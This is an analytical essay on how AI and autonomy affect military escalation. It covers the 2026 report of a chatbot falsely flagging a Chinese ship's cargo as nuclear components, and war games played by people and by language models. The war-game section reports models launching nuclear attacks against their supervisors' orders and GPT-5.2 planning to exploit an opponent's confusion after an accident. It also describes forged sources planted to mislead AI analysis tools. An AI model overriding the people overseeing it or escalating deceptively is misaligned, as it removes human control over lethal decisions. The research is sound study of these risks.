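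Altmann and Sauer recount that in 2016 the American official Robert Work promised not to delegate lethal authority to machines, but conceded that the United States might face a competitor more willing to do so and would then have to decide how best to compete. A European brigade that requires a second look at every target could have the same problem if it faced a Russian unit whose drones need no approval.

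A side's ability to stay cautious depends heavily on how well it expects to survive a first attack. For nuclear powers, Horowitz considers this the deciding factor. A state that is confident it could retaliate after a nuclear attack has little reason to accept the risks of automation. He expects states that feel more vulnerable, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted to automate. An opponent that makes such a state feel less secure may therefore face a more dangerous arsenal.

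### Pressure to strike first

In the 1950s, Schelling and others worked out why two governments that both want peace might still go to war. Each fears a surprise attack and knows that the other fears one too. Fast weapons could make this worse. If a leader believes that an opponent's first strike could destroy the country's sensors and command posts within minutes, waiting for proof of an attack would mean losing the means to answer it. The opponent can reason the same way, and so has a motive to strike even earlier. One side could then deliberately attack because of an ambiguous sign, such as drones taking off at an unusual hour, even though no machine had malfunctioned and neither side wanted a war.

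Altmann and Sauer think swarms strengthen the motive to attack first because they risk no soldiers, can be cheap, and come from many directions at once, which makes them hard to stop. A very small drone carries a few hundred grams at most, but that could be enough to damage an antenna, a sensor or an air intake that a nuclear force depends on. Altmann and Sauer argue that the possibility of such a strike would make nuclear powers more nervous, even if the attacker doubted it would work.

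Horowitz describes a related fear, that a country could lose a conventional war too quickly to make a reasoned decision about its nuclear weapons. A government with this fear might authorise lower commanders in advance to launch, or adopt "launch on warning", which means firing its missiles when sensors report an attack and before any warhead has landed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* records his point that fighting at machine speed can hasten defeat as well as victory.

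Better surveillance could have the same effect. Countries hide some of their nuclear missiles on submarines and trucks. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), the retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on Maven, calls it especially destabilising if AI could find and follow these missiles continuously, because their owners might feel they had to use them before losing them.

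But an attacker that finds a missile truck must still hit it. If the truck drives off at 40 kilometres an hour and the attacking missile takes ten minutes to arrive, the truck could be more than six kilometres away. The attacker would have to track and hit nearly all the trucks at once while their owner tried to hide them. At sea, small underwater drones have little power and can't easily communicate. Horowitz therefore doubts that AI alone will expose these forces, although he warns that faster progress in AI, batteries and communications could change that. He also notes that nuclear powers already plan for the possibility that they might lose a conventional war.

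These objections show that a disarming attack would be difficult. They do less to reassure a government that believes its rival has overcome the difficulties, and that government would act on its belief.

### Too little time to correct a false alarm

In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Altmann and Sauer mention other false alarms on both sides during and after the Cold War, caused by anything from sunlight on clouds to training tapes loaded by accident. People checked and held back each time, which they could do because missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours.

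When the rules require a response to an alarm before the supposed attack lands, a faster battlefield can leave too little time to check whether the alarm is real. The officer then accepts the machine's reading, or the military has already removed the officer from the process because people are too slow. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) describes how shrinking reaction times threaten to make the human in or on the loop a liability.

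Machine speed could also widen smaller wars. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, point out that none of the Cold War's proxy conflicts grew into a direct war between great powers. They attribute this partly to leaders having hours to decide. They expect AI to shorten that time, though they acknowledge it could also help governments manage crises.

False alarms can also come from outside early-warning systems. Shanahan worries about errors that pass from one program to another until they reach leaders who don't know that AI was involved. For example, an image-recognition program might label lorries as missile launchers. A second program then reports that the enemy's launchers have left their bases, and a language model includes this in a summary for the president's advisers. The advisers see three reports that agree, but all three rest on one mistake.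 A single old record misled the reviewers of the Minab strike in much the same way, even though they had days rather than minutes.

Software can also give leaders more time to decide. If a missile will land in 15 minutes and officers need nine to detect and assess it, the leader has six minutes left. If software cuts detection and assessment to three minutes, the leader has 12. Horowitz thinks faster detection could therefore reduce the pressure for a hasty launch. But the benefit depends on how the military uses the extra six minutes. It could add a second check, or it could remove the people who used to do the first one. The software would also have to be trained on simulated attacks, because there is no large collection of real ones, so it might fail on a signal nobody thought to simulate.

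### Malfunctions that look like attacks

Suppose a software fault causes an uncrewed boat to fire on a foreign patrol vessel. The foreign government sees the damage but not the fault. The boat's owner says that nobody ordered the attack, but a government that had planned it would say the same. If the foreign government retaliates, the boat's owner will see the retaliation as an unprovoked attack, because it knows it did not intend the first one.

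Horowitz notes that an accident is hard to prove when the cause is in software, and that outsiders can't directly observe how autonomous a system is. To prove that one of its boats acted by accident, the owner might have to reveal code that would help an enemy defeat the others.

The Forge essay cites an older case from the war between Iran and Iraq. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The essay blames the ship's automated Aegis combat system for identifying the airliner as an attacking fighter, but the crew shared in the error because they fired despite conflicting data. Washington called the shooting an accident, while Iran's leaders treated it as deliberate. Ayatollah Khomeini called it a "barbaric massacre" and urged Iranians to go to the front and fight America.

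The case is good evidence that a government may refuse to believe that an attack was an accident, but weaker evidence that such disbelief widens wars. Iran had fought Iraq for almost eight years, and it accepted a United Nations ceasefire resolution about two weeks after the attack. Its leaders could believe the attack was deliberate and still decide that they could not sustain a larger war.

Whether an accident widens a conflict also depends heavily on who caused it. When Ukrainian drones hit a Latvian oil facility, Kyiv blamed jamming. Latvia had good reason to believe this, because Ukraine gains nothing from bombing a partner. It would have found the same explanation much harder to accept from Moscow.

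A claim of malfunction may sometimes help two governments avoid a war that neither wants, because they can agree to blame the software whether or not either believes it. But if a state blames its software too often, no one will believe the explanation when it is true.

### Boldness when no soldiers are at risk

A leader who would hesitate to send a pilot over a rival's coast may readily send a drone, because it has no crew to be killed or taken hostage. If many leaders reason this way, drones will meet foreign forces more often, and sooner or later one of these encounters will exceed what the other side will tolerate. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take greater risks when the consequences fall on someone else. Altmann and Sauer expect the effect to be strongest in democracies, where leaders lose votes when soldiers die. The effect depends on the absence of a crew rather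 than on speed, so a slow drone under remote control would also produce it.

The most worrying example in The Forge began on 10 February 2018, when an armed Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israeli airspace. Israel shot it down and then attacked the airbase it had come from. Syrian missiles brought down one of the attacking Israeli F-16s, and Israel responded by striking Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus. The exchange ended only after Russia intervened. The essay considers it highly unlikely that Iran would have risked a crewed aircraft against Israel's air defences. This is plausible, but the essay gives no evidence from inside the Iranian government. People made the later decisions at human speed. The exchange grew most after Syria shot down a crewed aircraft, which suggests that such a loss is still a clear threshold.

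Iran's destruction of an American drone in 2019 supports both sides of the argument. The Revolutionary Guards shot down an RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large uncrewed surveillance aircraft, over the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump ordered a retaliatory strike but cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, out of concern about escalation and proportionality. American forces instead launched cyberattacks on Iranian radars and missile batteries.

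The Forge interprets this as escalation, because the absence of a pilot tempted Iran into attacking an American aircraft and the conflict then spread into cyberspace. But the absence of a pilot also made it easier for Trump to stop. He could ask whether a lost machine justified killing Iranians, which would have been much harder to ask if an American airman had died. Iran reportedly calculated that shooting down a drone would not change the situation much, and it was mostly right, since the United States did not bomb Iran in response. Players in war games have also retaliated less for a lost drone than for a lost crewed aircraft.

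Drones may make incidents more common but each incident less dangerous. If incidents became three times as frequent but each was only a fifth as likely to lead to war, the overall risk of war would fall by 40 per cent. If each was instead half as likely to lead to war, the overall risk would rise by 50 per cent. Nobody has good figures for either effect. A drone's lack of crew also avoids deaths only when the drone is the target, since a drone that attacks a crewed ship can still kill the people aboard.

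### A threat that no one can call off

Automation might sometimes prevent a war by making a threat more believable. Horowitz argues this with an alternative version of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, summarised in the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*. In the real crisis, American warships blockaded Cuba, and Moscow could hope that an American officer would hesitate to fire on a Soviet ship. In the imagined version, autonomous weapons on the American ships fire at any Soviet ship that breaks the blockade. If Moscow knows this, it can no longer count on hesitation and has to choose between turning back and starting a war, so it might well turn back.

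The idea comes from Schelling's work on brinkmanship. In a game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash.

Giving up control to automatic weapons deters an opponent only if the opponent believes it has happened. Washington would have had to convince Moscow that the weapons were automatic and that no one had kept a way to switch them off, and Moscow might have suspected a bluff. Showing the weapons would not have helped. Altmann and Sauer, discussing how to verify a ban, explain that a remotely controlled weapon and an autonomous one can look identical, and that the difference may come down to one box an operator ticks on a screen. Even if inspectors saw the software, its owner could change it minutes after they left.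 If the Soviets had wrongly assumed a bluff and sailed on, the weapons would have fired when both governments would rather have stopped them.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat stronger. They asked British participants to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO responds with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version, Vladimir Putin decides whether to launch, and in the other, an AI system launches automatically. Among 800 members of the public, the automated version raised the estimated chance of a nuclear launch by about 12 percentage points and that of an accidental launch by about 13 points.

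The 117 members of Parliament considered a launch about equally likely in both versions, at just under 40 per cent, but were about nine percentage points less willing to cross Russia's line when a machine would decide. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates for the machine, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

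Participants learned from the scenario that British and American intelligence had confirmed the automatic system was switched on. The study therefore shows what a credible automated threat might achieve, but not how a government could make one credible. Leaders also have a strong reason not to try, because committing to an automatic response gives up control over how a conflict grows, which Horowitz observes they usually want to keep.

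### Why militaries may not automate that far

All these dangers assume that militaries can build fast autonomous systems and will trust them. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, questions whether they can build them. In his view, commercial AI succeeds because business offers favourable conditions, such as plentiful data, many chances to practise, and laws that companies obey. War lacks these conditions because battles are rare, enemies hide and deceive, and no court enforces the rules between the warring sides.

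Lindsay's main historical example is Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative of the 1980s, a plan for a largely automatic shield against Soviet missiles. Critics at the time feared that it would escalate a crisis automatically. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of its advisory panels because he believed that nobody could write software reliable enough to work the first time it was used. The designers could not know in advance what enemy missiles and decoys would look like, and they could not test the software in a real attack. Military software normally becomes reliable because people repair it in the field. Parnas described programmers flying out to navy ships by helicopter, and notes on fixing errors written on the walls of trucks in Vietnam. A missile war of 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

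Lindsay therefore expects militaries to use AI mostly in orderly, bureaucratic settings. He foresees unmanageable complexity and long, limited conflicts rather than sudden wars between machines.

Events since 2023 have made part of this argument outdated. Russian drones now apparently choose targets in the chaos of the war in Ukraine, and AI models are far more capable than those Lindsay was writing about. But the war also supports him in one way, because both armies improve their drones by constantly changing them after seeing them fail. Two navies in a ten-minute crisis would have no time to do this, and even a more capable model would be facing the opponent's system for the first time.

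Horowitz argues that militaries also show restraint because they want their weapons to work. Doubts about testing have slowed the adoption of AI in the American armed forces, and caution is greatest with nuclear weapons. Even Perimeter, a Soviet system meant to ensure retaliation if the country's leaders were dead, is generally thought to have passed launch authority to officers instead of firing by itself.

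The difficulty of building reliable systems makes the world safer only if militaries recognise that difficulty. Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, and to judge it accurately only with experience. He thinks the danger is greatest when enthusiasm leads a military to field a system that still has serious faults. A military that punishes delay more than error is more likely to field systems at that stage.

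## The false report about a Chinese ship in 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. An intelligence report had said the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. That conclusion came from a chatbot and was wrong. Officials found the mistake and called off the operation shortly before it was due to begin.

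Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Their account relies on four unnamed sources, and the Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied it. Dozens of other outlets repeated the story, but they relied on CNN's reporting and so do not corroborate it.

Some parts of the story have better support than others. All four sources said the military moved to intercept the ship. Only two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. UDN adds that one person said both, so these details come from three people.

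### From a cargo manifest to a boarding party

Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, had gathered intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of goods on board. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear-weapon components.

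The analyst could have checked the entry in the manifest and looked for the intercept that supposedly linked it to a weapons programme. This takes some expertise, because many goods have both civilian and military uses. A vacuum pump, for instance, can go to a food factory or a uranium enrichment plant. The answer may also have seemed plausible. Bellini (2026), in *Chinese dual-use electronics are helping Iran and Russia build deadlier drones*, describes Chinese companies whose electronics and engines end up in Iranian drones and missiles, though nothing connects this ship to that trade.

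A claim about something very rare can seem plausible and still probably be false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one manifest in 1,000 includes nuclear components, and a chatbot flags all of these but also wrongly flags one in 100 harmless manifests. Out of 100,000 manifests, it would correctly flag 100 and wrongly flag 999. Only about one alarm in 11 would be real, even though the chatbot was right about 99 per cent of the harmless cargoes. An analyst should therefore want much stronger evidence for a nuclear shipment than for an ordinary one.

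The Cipher Brief's *Sustaining Decision Advantage* recounts that American intelligence agencies had already adopted common standards after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the false assessment of Iraq's weapons. The methods behind these standards encourage analysts to "show their work" and to deal openly with uncertainty. But Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that, according to officials who spoke to CNN, no single set of rules covers how to verify information from AI tools, and different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards. Hegseth's January strategy aimed to give leading AI models to all three million of the department's personnel.

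Nobody has published the analyst's own explanation. According to TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*, it is unclear whether the analyst ever suspected that the chatbot had misread the material. Intelligence officials told CNN that AI puts analysts under pressure to produce reports faster, and that younger analysts may trust it too readily. Defense One (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results, and relied on them even when they knew the results were wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". It is similar to automation bias and could explain the analyst's behaviour, but the study was not about this case.

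### Why the familiar format mattered

The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. This added no evidence, but it changed how other people read the claim. Chip.pl's *Fałszywy raport AI poruszył wojsko. To już nie jest zabawna halucynacja chatbota* (2026) compares this step to money laundering, with authority in place of money. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer knows where it came from and can be suspicious, but the next person receives an official document from a trained analyst through the usual channel and reasonably assumes that somebody has checked it.

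Later readers could have asked which intercept supported the claim, whether any other agency agreed, and whether anyone had seen the goods. They might also have asked whether the analyst had used AI, but the report's format gave them little reason to. The officials who stopped the operation had to find out for themselves that the analyst had used AI, which suggests that the report did not state it prominently.

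Commanders had less opportunity to check the evidence and more reason to act. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes how they treated the report as accurate and began planning. This may have been reasonable, since a force can sensibly send up aircraft and ready a boarding team while analysts check the intelligence, as long as the operation can't go ahead without their confirmation. The published accounts don't establish whether that confirmation was required here.

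### What stopped the operation

Shortly before the planned boarding, officials went back to the original data and found that the identification of the cargo did not hold up, according to Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino*, an Argentine account. It is not known who they were or what made them look. If this was a routine check before any boarding, the military had a working safeguard, though a late one. But if it happened only because one officer had doubts, the next false report might get through.

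People were in the loop throughout. The analyst chose to ask the chatbot and circulate its answer, and commanders chose to prepare an operation. At most steps, human involvement made the mistake more credible, because each person who passed the report on seemed to vouch for it. The repeated reviews before the Minab strike had a similar effect.

The target didn't require machine speed. A cargo ship travelling at 28 kilometres an hour covers about 670 kilometres in a day, so officials would normally have hours or days to check a claim about its cargo. They might have had less if the ship was about to enter an Iranian port, but its destination is not public. Officials still had time to find the mistake after preparations had begun, so checking the claim before the report went out would probably have caused little delay. Much of the hurry seems to have come from the organisation and the war around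 it, and one of CNN's sources said AI lets people "get to a bad idea faster".

### What is still unknown

CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, and no one has published its name or the date of the incident. *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只……* (2026), an article in the Chinese-language edition of Global Times (环球时报), does not identify the ship either.

It is also unknown whether the tool was a commercial chatbot or a government one. A former senior official told CNN that the difference may not matter much: "The internal tools are mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick." The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* mentions GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, which Hegseth promoted as a way to "conduct deep research, format documents" and analyse video. The first two functions match what the analyst did, but nobody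 has shown that the analyst used GenAI.mil.

Accounts also differ on how the chatbot got the secret material. Most say it combined public sources with intelligence in government databases, which would suggest the tool had access to classified networks. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst fed both kinds of information into the chatbot. If the analyst did that with a commercial product on the open internet, the incident was also a serious security breach.

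"Preparing to board" could describe a team sitting in a helicopter or one collecting its equipment on a ship hours away, so it is hard to judge how close the team came to boarding. There is no public evidence that Beijing knew about the plan before CNN reported it. The ship's crew may have noticed aircraft nearby, but military aircraft were common in the region during the war.

### "Almost started a war"

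The most quoted phrase in the story comes from a single source, who called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". Several other things would have had to go wrong before a war started.

The false report would have led to war only if four steps had followed. First, the late check had to fail, so that Americans boarded the ship. Second, the boarding had to turn violent, or Chinese leaders had to decide that an armed search on a false charge called for a military response. Third, the American military had to answer with greater force. Fourth, both governments had to keep fighting after they understood what had happened. If each step had an even chance, the risk of war would have been about 6 per cent. Nobody knows the real odds, and the steps are not independent, since a death during the boarding would have made every later step more likely.

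In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. An inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. China protested angrily, but there was no fighting. That precedent makes a diplomatic crisis look more likely than a war, and The Maritime Executive judges the 2026 case the same way. But the precedent is only partly reassuring, because China agreed to the inspection in 1993, while in 2026 armed Americans were preparing to board during a war with one of China's partners.

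Chinese leaders might also have dismissed the explanation that a chatbot had made a mistake as an excuse, or refused to take Washington's calls, as they did during the 2023 balloon incident. The channel for AI incidents that the two governments announced in September did not yet exist. "Almost started a war" is therefore fair in the sense that the military came close to taking a step whose consequences it could not have controlled, though war was not the likely result.

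The incident is evidence for Shanahan's concern about AI errors that reach leaders unrecognised, because a boarding would have been a deliberate act based on false information. It is not evidence about loops of automatic replies, since no weapon acted by itself and no Chinese system reacted to an American one.

American intelligence made serious mistakes long before chatbots existed. 环球时报 reports that Chinese social media users accused the military of blaming AI for its own failings, and recalls the false claims about Iraq's weapons and the mistaken bombing of the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. The objection is reasonable, since a careless analyst could have misread the manifest without any software. But the chatbot reduced the effort involved, letting one person quickly produce a detailed and professional-looking false report. One of CNN's sources said similar errors have occurred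 elsewhere in the intelligence agencies since these tools spread.

### The official response

Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions. Central Command did not immediately reply to the AFP news agency, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). A Defense Department official told The Daily Beast that the department does not discuss specific intelligence reports or alleged operations and was committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs" (*Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*).

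Within two days, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for investigations. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that they wrote to Hegseth and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, asking them to give their departments' internal watchdogs, the inspectors general, unrestricted access. The letter covered both the ship and the school strike in Minab, where AI's role is disputed. The senators also wanted the watchdogs to see any similar cases not yet public, according to Report, an Azerbaijani news agency. By early December, no inspector general had published findings.

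The senators wrote that good standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". This is nearly the opposite of Hegseth's ranking of risks. No procedure can guarantee the absence of errors, since human analysts make them too. It would be easier to enforce a rule that each report must state where AI contributed and that a second person must check those parts against the original sources.

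In China, the Global Times article *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* quoted scholars but no government official. Shen Yi of Fudan University wanted China and the United States to set up ways to keep technical failures from becoming security crises, and said this would not require them to share algorithms or military data. Tian Feng, formerly of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, recommended the old practice of checking information against several sources.

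### When someone plants the false information

As far as anyone knows, nobody set out to deceive the analyst, but an enemy could. In August 2026, about a month before CNN's story, Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads Special Operations Command, warned a meeting in Honolulu that simple AI tools were letting hostile groups undermine leaders' confidence in digital information. Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* reports his concern that doubt about what is true would make it harder for the United States to unite against an attack. His staff had pranked him with AI-made fakes that an outsider probably could not have recognised.

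Bradley did not mention the ship in the published remarks, though the analyst worked for his command. The two problems are closely related, because software that combines public and secret sources can also take in forged material. *USSOCOM racing against adversaries to weaponize commercial technology* (Taylor, 2026) describes products shown at a special operations conference in May that turn news, social media and forum posts into targeting intelligence. At the same event, Bradley called today's information environment "crowdsourced, exploitable".

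A third country that wanted to provoke a clash between Washington and Beijing could post a forged shipping document online and have fake accounts on several forums discuss it. A chatbot might count the document and the posts as separate sources and connect them to a genuine intercept that mentions the ship for an ordinary reason. Checking against several sources, as Tian recommends, would catch this only if the analyst traced each source to its origin. Bradley also expects AI agents to break into military databases and alter the records, and he said the government was putting considerable effort into protecting its data.

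Greater suspicion also carries risks. An American counter-intelligence official told Defense One that AI had made deception "scalable" and that every source of information would become increasingly suspect. After a few false alarms, commanders may demand so much proof that they dismiss a real shipment or attack. An enemy could exploit this by flooding analysts with obvious fakes before acting.

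## What war games and experiments show about escalation and oversight

In war games, which are simulated conflicts, and in experiments, researchers can vary one factor, such as whether a lost aircraft had a crew, and compare the decisions people make. They can't rerun a real case, such as that of the Chinese ship, with a more suspicious analyst. But players may take more risks in a game than they would in a real crisis, because nobody dies when they choose badly.

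### Human players and lost drones

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a war game in which players could set how much autonomy their systems had. Players used the settings to signal resolve, and the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. RAND also concluded that crewed systems may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, and that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signs that a rival wants to de-escalate.

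RAND called this work exploratory. One game can show that fast machines may cause escalation nobody wanted, but not how often this would happen or whether the same players would have avoided it with slower machines.

In *Game of Drones*, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg (2019) describes war games he designed to isolate the effect of whether a downed aircraft had a crew. In autumn 2017, he randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams, each acting as an American planning cell. All seven teams read that an invented country, Katunia, had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. For four teams the aircraft was a Predator drone, and for the other three it was a plane whose four crew members had died. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

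*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports that none of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike, while all three teams that lost a crewed aircraft did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, shows of force or fighter escorts for later flights. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one officer said. Two of the teams that lost a crew also wanted to send troops into Katunia to recover the bodies.

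Seven teams are a very small sample, but the split is unlikely to be chance. If three teams would have chosen to strike whether or not the aircraft they lost had a crew, the probability that those were exactly the three that had lost a crew is 1 in 35.

In the games, every crew member died, so the results can't separate the effect of the deaths from the effect of losing a crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg therefore surveyed 158 American officers and told some of them that the pilot had been rescued or captured. On average, those officers still chose stronger responses than officers who had read about a drone. Russia also responded more strongly to the loss of a crewed aircraft in 2015. It publicly ignored the loss of a drone that Turkey shot down in October, but when Turkey shot down a crewed jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

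RAND's game and Lin-Greenberg's tested different things, which may explain why uncrewed systems led to escalation in the first and restrained it in the second. Lin-Greenberg varied whether anyone was on board. His drones had human pilots on the ground, and his teams had half an hour to think. RAND's players had machines that acted at their own speed. A fleet of autonomous drones could have both effects if commanders cared little about losing a drone but the software opened fire before they could decide anything.

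A more serious question is whether restraint is an advantage. If a government won't fight over a drone, its rival can shoot drones down at little risk, which may be why RAND found that crewed systems could deter better. In a review of Lin-Greenberg's 2025 book, *The Remote Revolution*, Alnajar reports that surveyed officers were five times more likely to shoot down an uncrewed Shahed 129 than an equally threatening crewed aircraft. Alnajar objects that the book never determines whether more frequent but milder conflicts result in more violence overall or less. Lin-Greenberg's games couldn't settle this, because each team responded only once, to an enemy whose moves he had scripted.

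### Early games between language models

Researchers can run war games between language models hundreds of times, which is hardly possible with busy officers. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran games that each lasted 14 simulated days, with one model playing the leaders of all eight countries in a game. Each day, every country chose from 27 kinds of action, from peace talks to nuclear attack.

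All five models tested escalated at first. Elbaum and Panter (2025) report in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that the worst was a version of GPT-4 without the usual extra training on human ratings of its answers. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and nuclear attacks were rare. Those models are several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but later researchers have reused the war game.

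Its scoring shows how much a result can depend on the designers' choices. Actions scored from −2 points, for steps such as disarmament, to 60 for a nuclear attack, so 30 peaceful acts cancelled out one nuclear attack. If the designers had set the nuclear score at 600, a model that rarely used nuclear weapons would have looked much worse than one that constantly threatened its neighbours.

Elbaum and Panter used the same game to test whether ordinary users could make a model less aggressive. They chose Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran the game ten times for each setting. One change adjusted the model's "temperature", which controls how often it picks a less likely word, and the others added a few lines to its instructions.

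| Setting | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, temperature 1 | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Added summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | −8% |
| Added request to balance aims against risk | 4.61 | −28% |
| Added request to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | −57% |

The most effective addition to the instructions, which were about 1,800 words long, was fewer than 50 words. The ten games included about six nuclear attacks without it and none with it.

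Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. One small model is weak evidence for this, particularly as every setting still produced some escalation. The game also didn't measure whether a country achieved its aims, so a model that disarmed while a neighbour invaded would have scored very well.

Lowering a model's temperature makes it keep to its most likely answer. This removes rare, wild choices but doesn't in itself make the model more peaceful. If the most likely answer in a crisis is a threat, a model at low temperature will make that threat nearly every time. If a sentence or two can calm a model, a different sentence could presumably make it more aggressive.

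Other researchers have since found similar behaviour in newer models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that Xu and colleagues tested 12 of them in 2025, including some that reason at length before answering. In those simulations, models launched nuclear attacks against their supervisors' orders, and better reasoning did not prevent this.

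### A nuclear crisis with a deadline

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the most detailed of the newer war games. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, each side predicted the other's next move, announced its intentions, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time, from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

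In every game, at least one side made nuclear threats or displayed its nuclear forces. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. The opponent de-escalated after a nuclear threat or attack in only a quarter of the 268 cases where Payne could observe what followed.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position.

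All-out nuclear war happened three times in the games, but a model chose it only once. Gemini did so by the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. The other two wars resulted from simulated accidents, in which the game randomly replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one. Both crises were already severe, because GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one and a wider nuclear campaign in the other.

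These accidents are a useful test of accidental escalation because only the side that had one knew it was unintended, and the opponent had to guess whether the action was deliberate. Some models treated this confusion as an opportunity. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its rival might now believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably, and that it could take advantage of this belief.

GPT-5.2's behaviour also depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline, and lost all four of those it played against other models. When there was a deadline, it used them in every game and won six of eight. A safety test without a deadline would therefore have made this model look cautious.

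Payne's finding about deadlines is only indirectly relevant to machine-led tempo. The deadline was a final turn after which a losing side could no longer recover. It didn't reduce the time the model had to think about each move, as a shorter review time would for an officer. Each deadline also belonged to a particular scenario, so Payne can't fully separate its effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

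### How goals and answer options change the result

Payne's results might reflect the game's design as much as the models. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers in which the models set their own goals and described their moves freely. The countries avoided war, even after one received new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only after the researchers instructed that country to settle the dispute on its own terms.

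League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their games differed from Payne's in at least two ways, the goals and the free choice of moves. They acknowledge they don't know which of these differences mattered. Running one model thousands of times wouldn't show which did, because every run would share the same bias. They propose varying one feature at a time while keeping the model and scenario the same.

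A much larger test, by CSIS and Scale AI, used single questions instead of a game. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models across 151 scenarios. In 76 of the scenarios, the model advised a nuclear-armed state in a crisis and chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

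Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so its results can be compared across them. It almost never recommended nuclear use in answer to Jensen's questions, but it chose nuclear use at least once in every one of Payne's deadline games. Part of the gap arises because Jensen's results are counted by answer and Payne's by game. If a model used nuclear weapons on 2 per cent of its turns, it would do so at least once in about 20 per cent of games lasting 11 turns, the average length of Payne's deadline games. The rest must come from the situation, because in Payne's games GPT-5.2 risked permanent defeat and faced an opponent that was also escalating.

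The answers that models can choose from also affect the results. Jensen and colleagues repeated a small sample of questions with "none of the above" as an extra option. On arms control, where the original choice was only whether to cooperate, models picked the new option 14 times out of 24, and each time proposed cooperation with conditions. The yes-or-no version had made them look more opposed to arms control than they were. On the crisis questions, models picked the new option 12 times out of 64.

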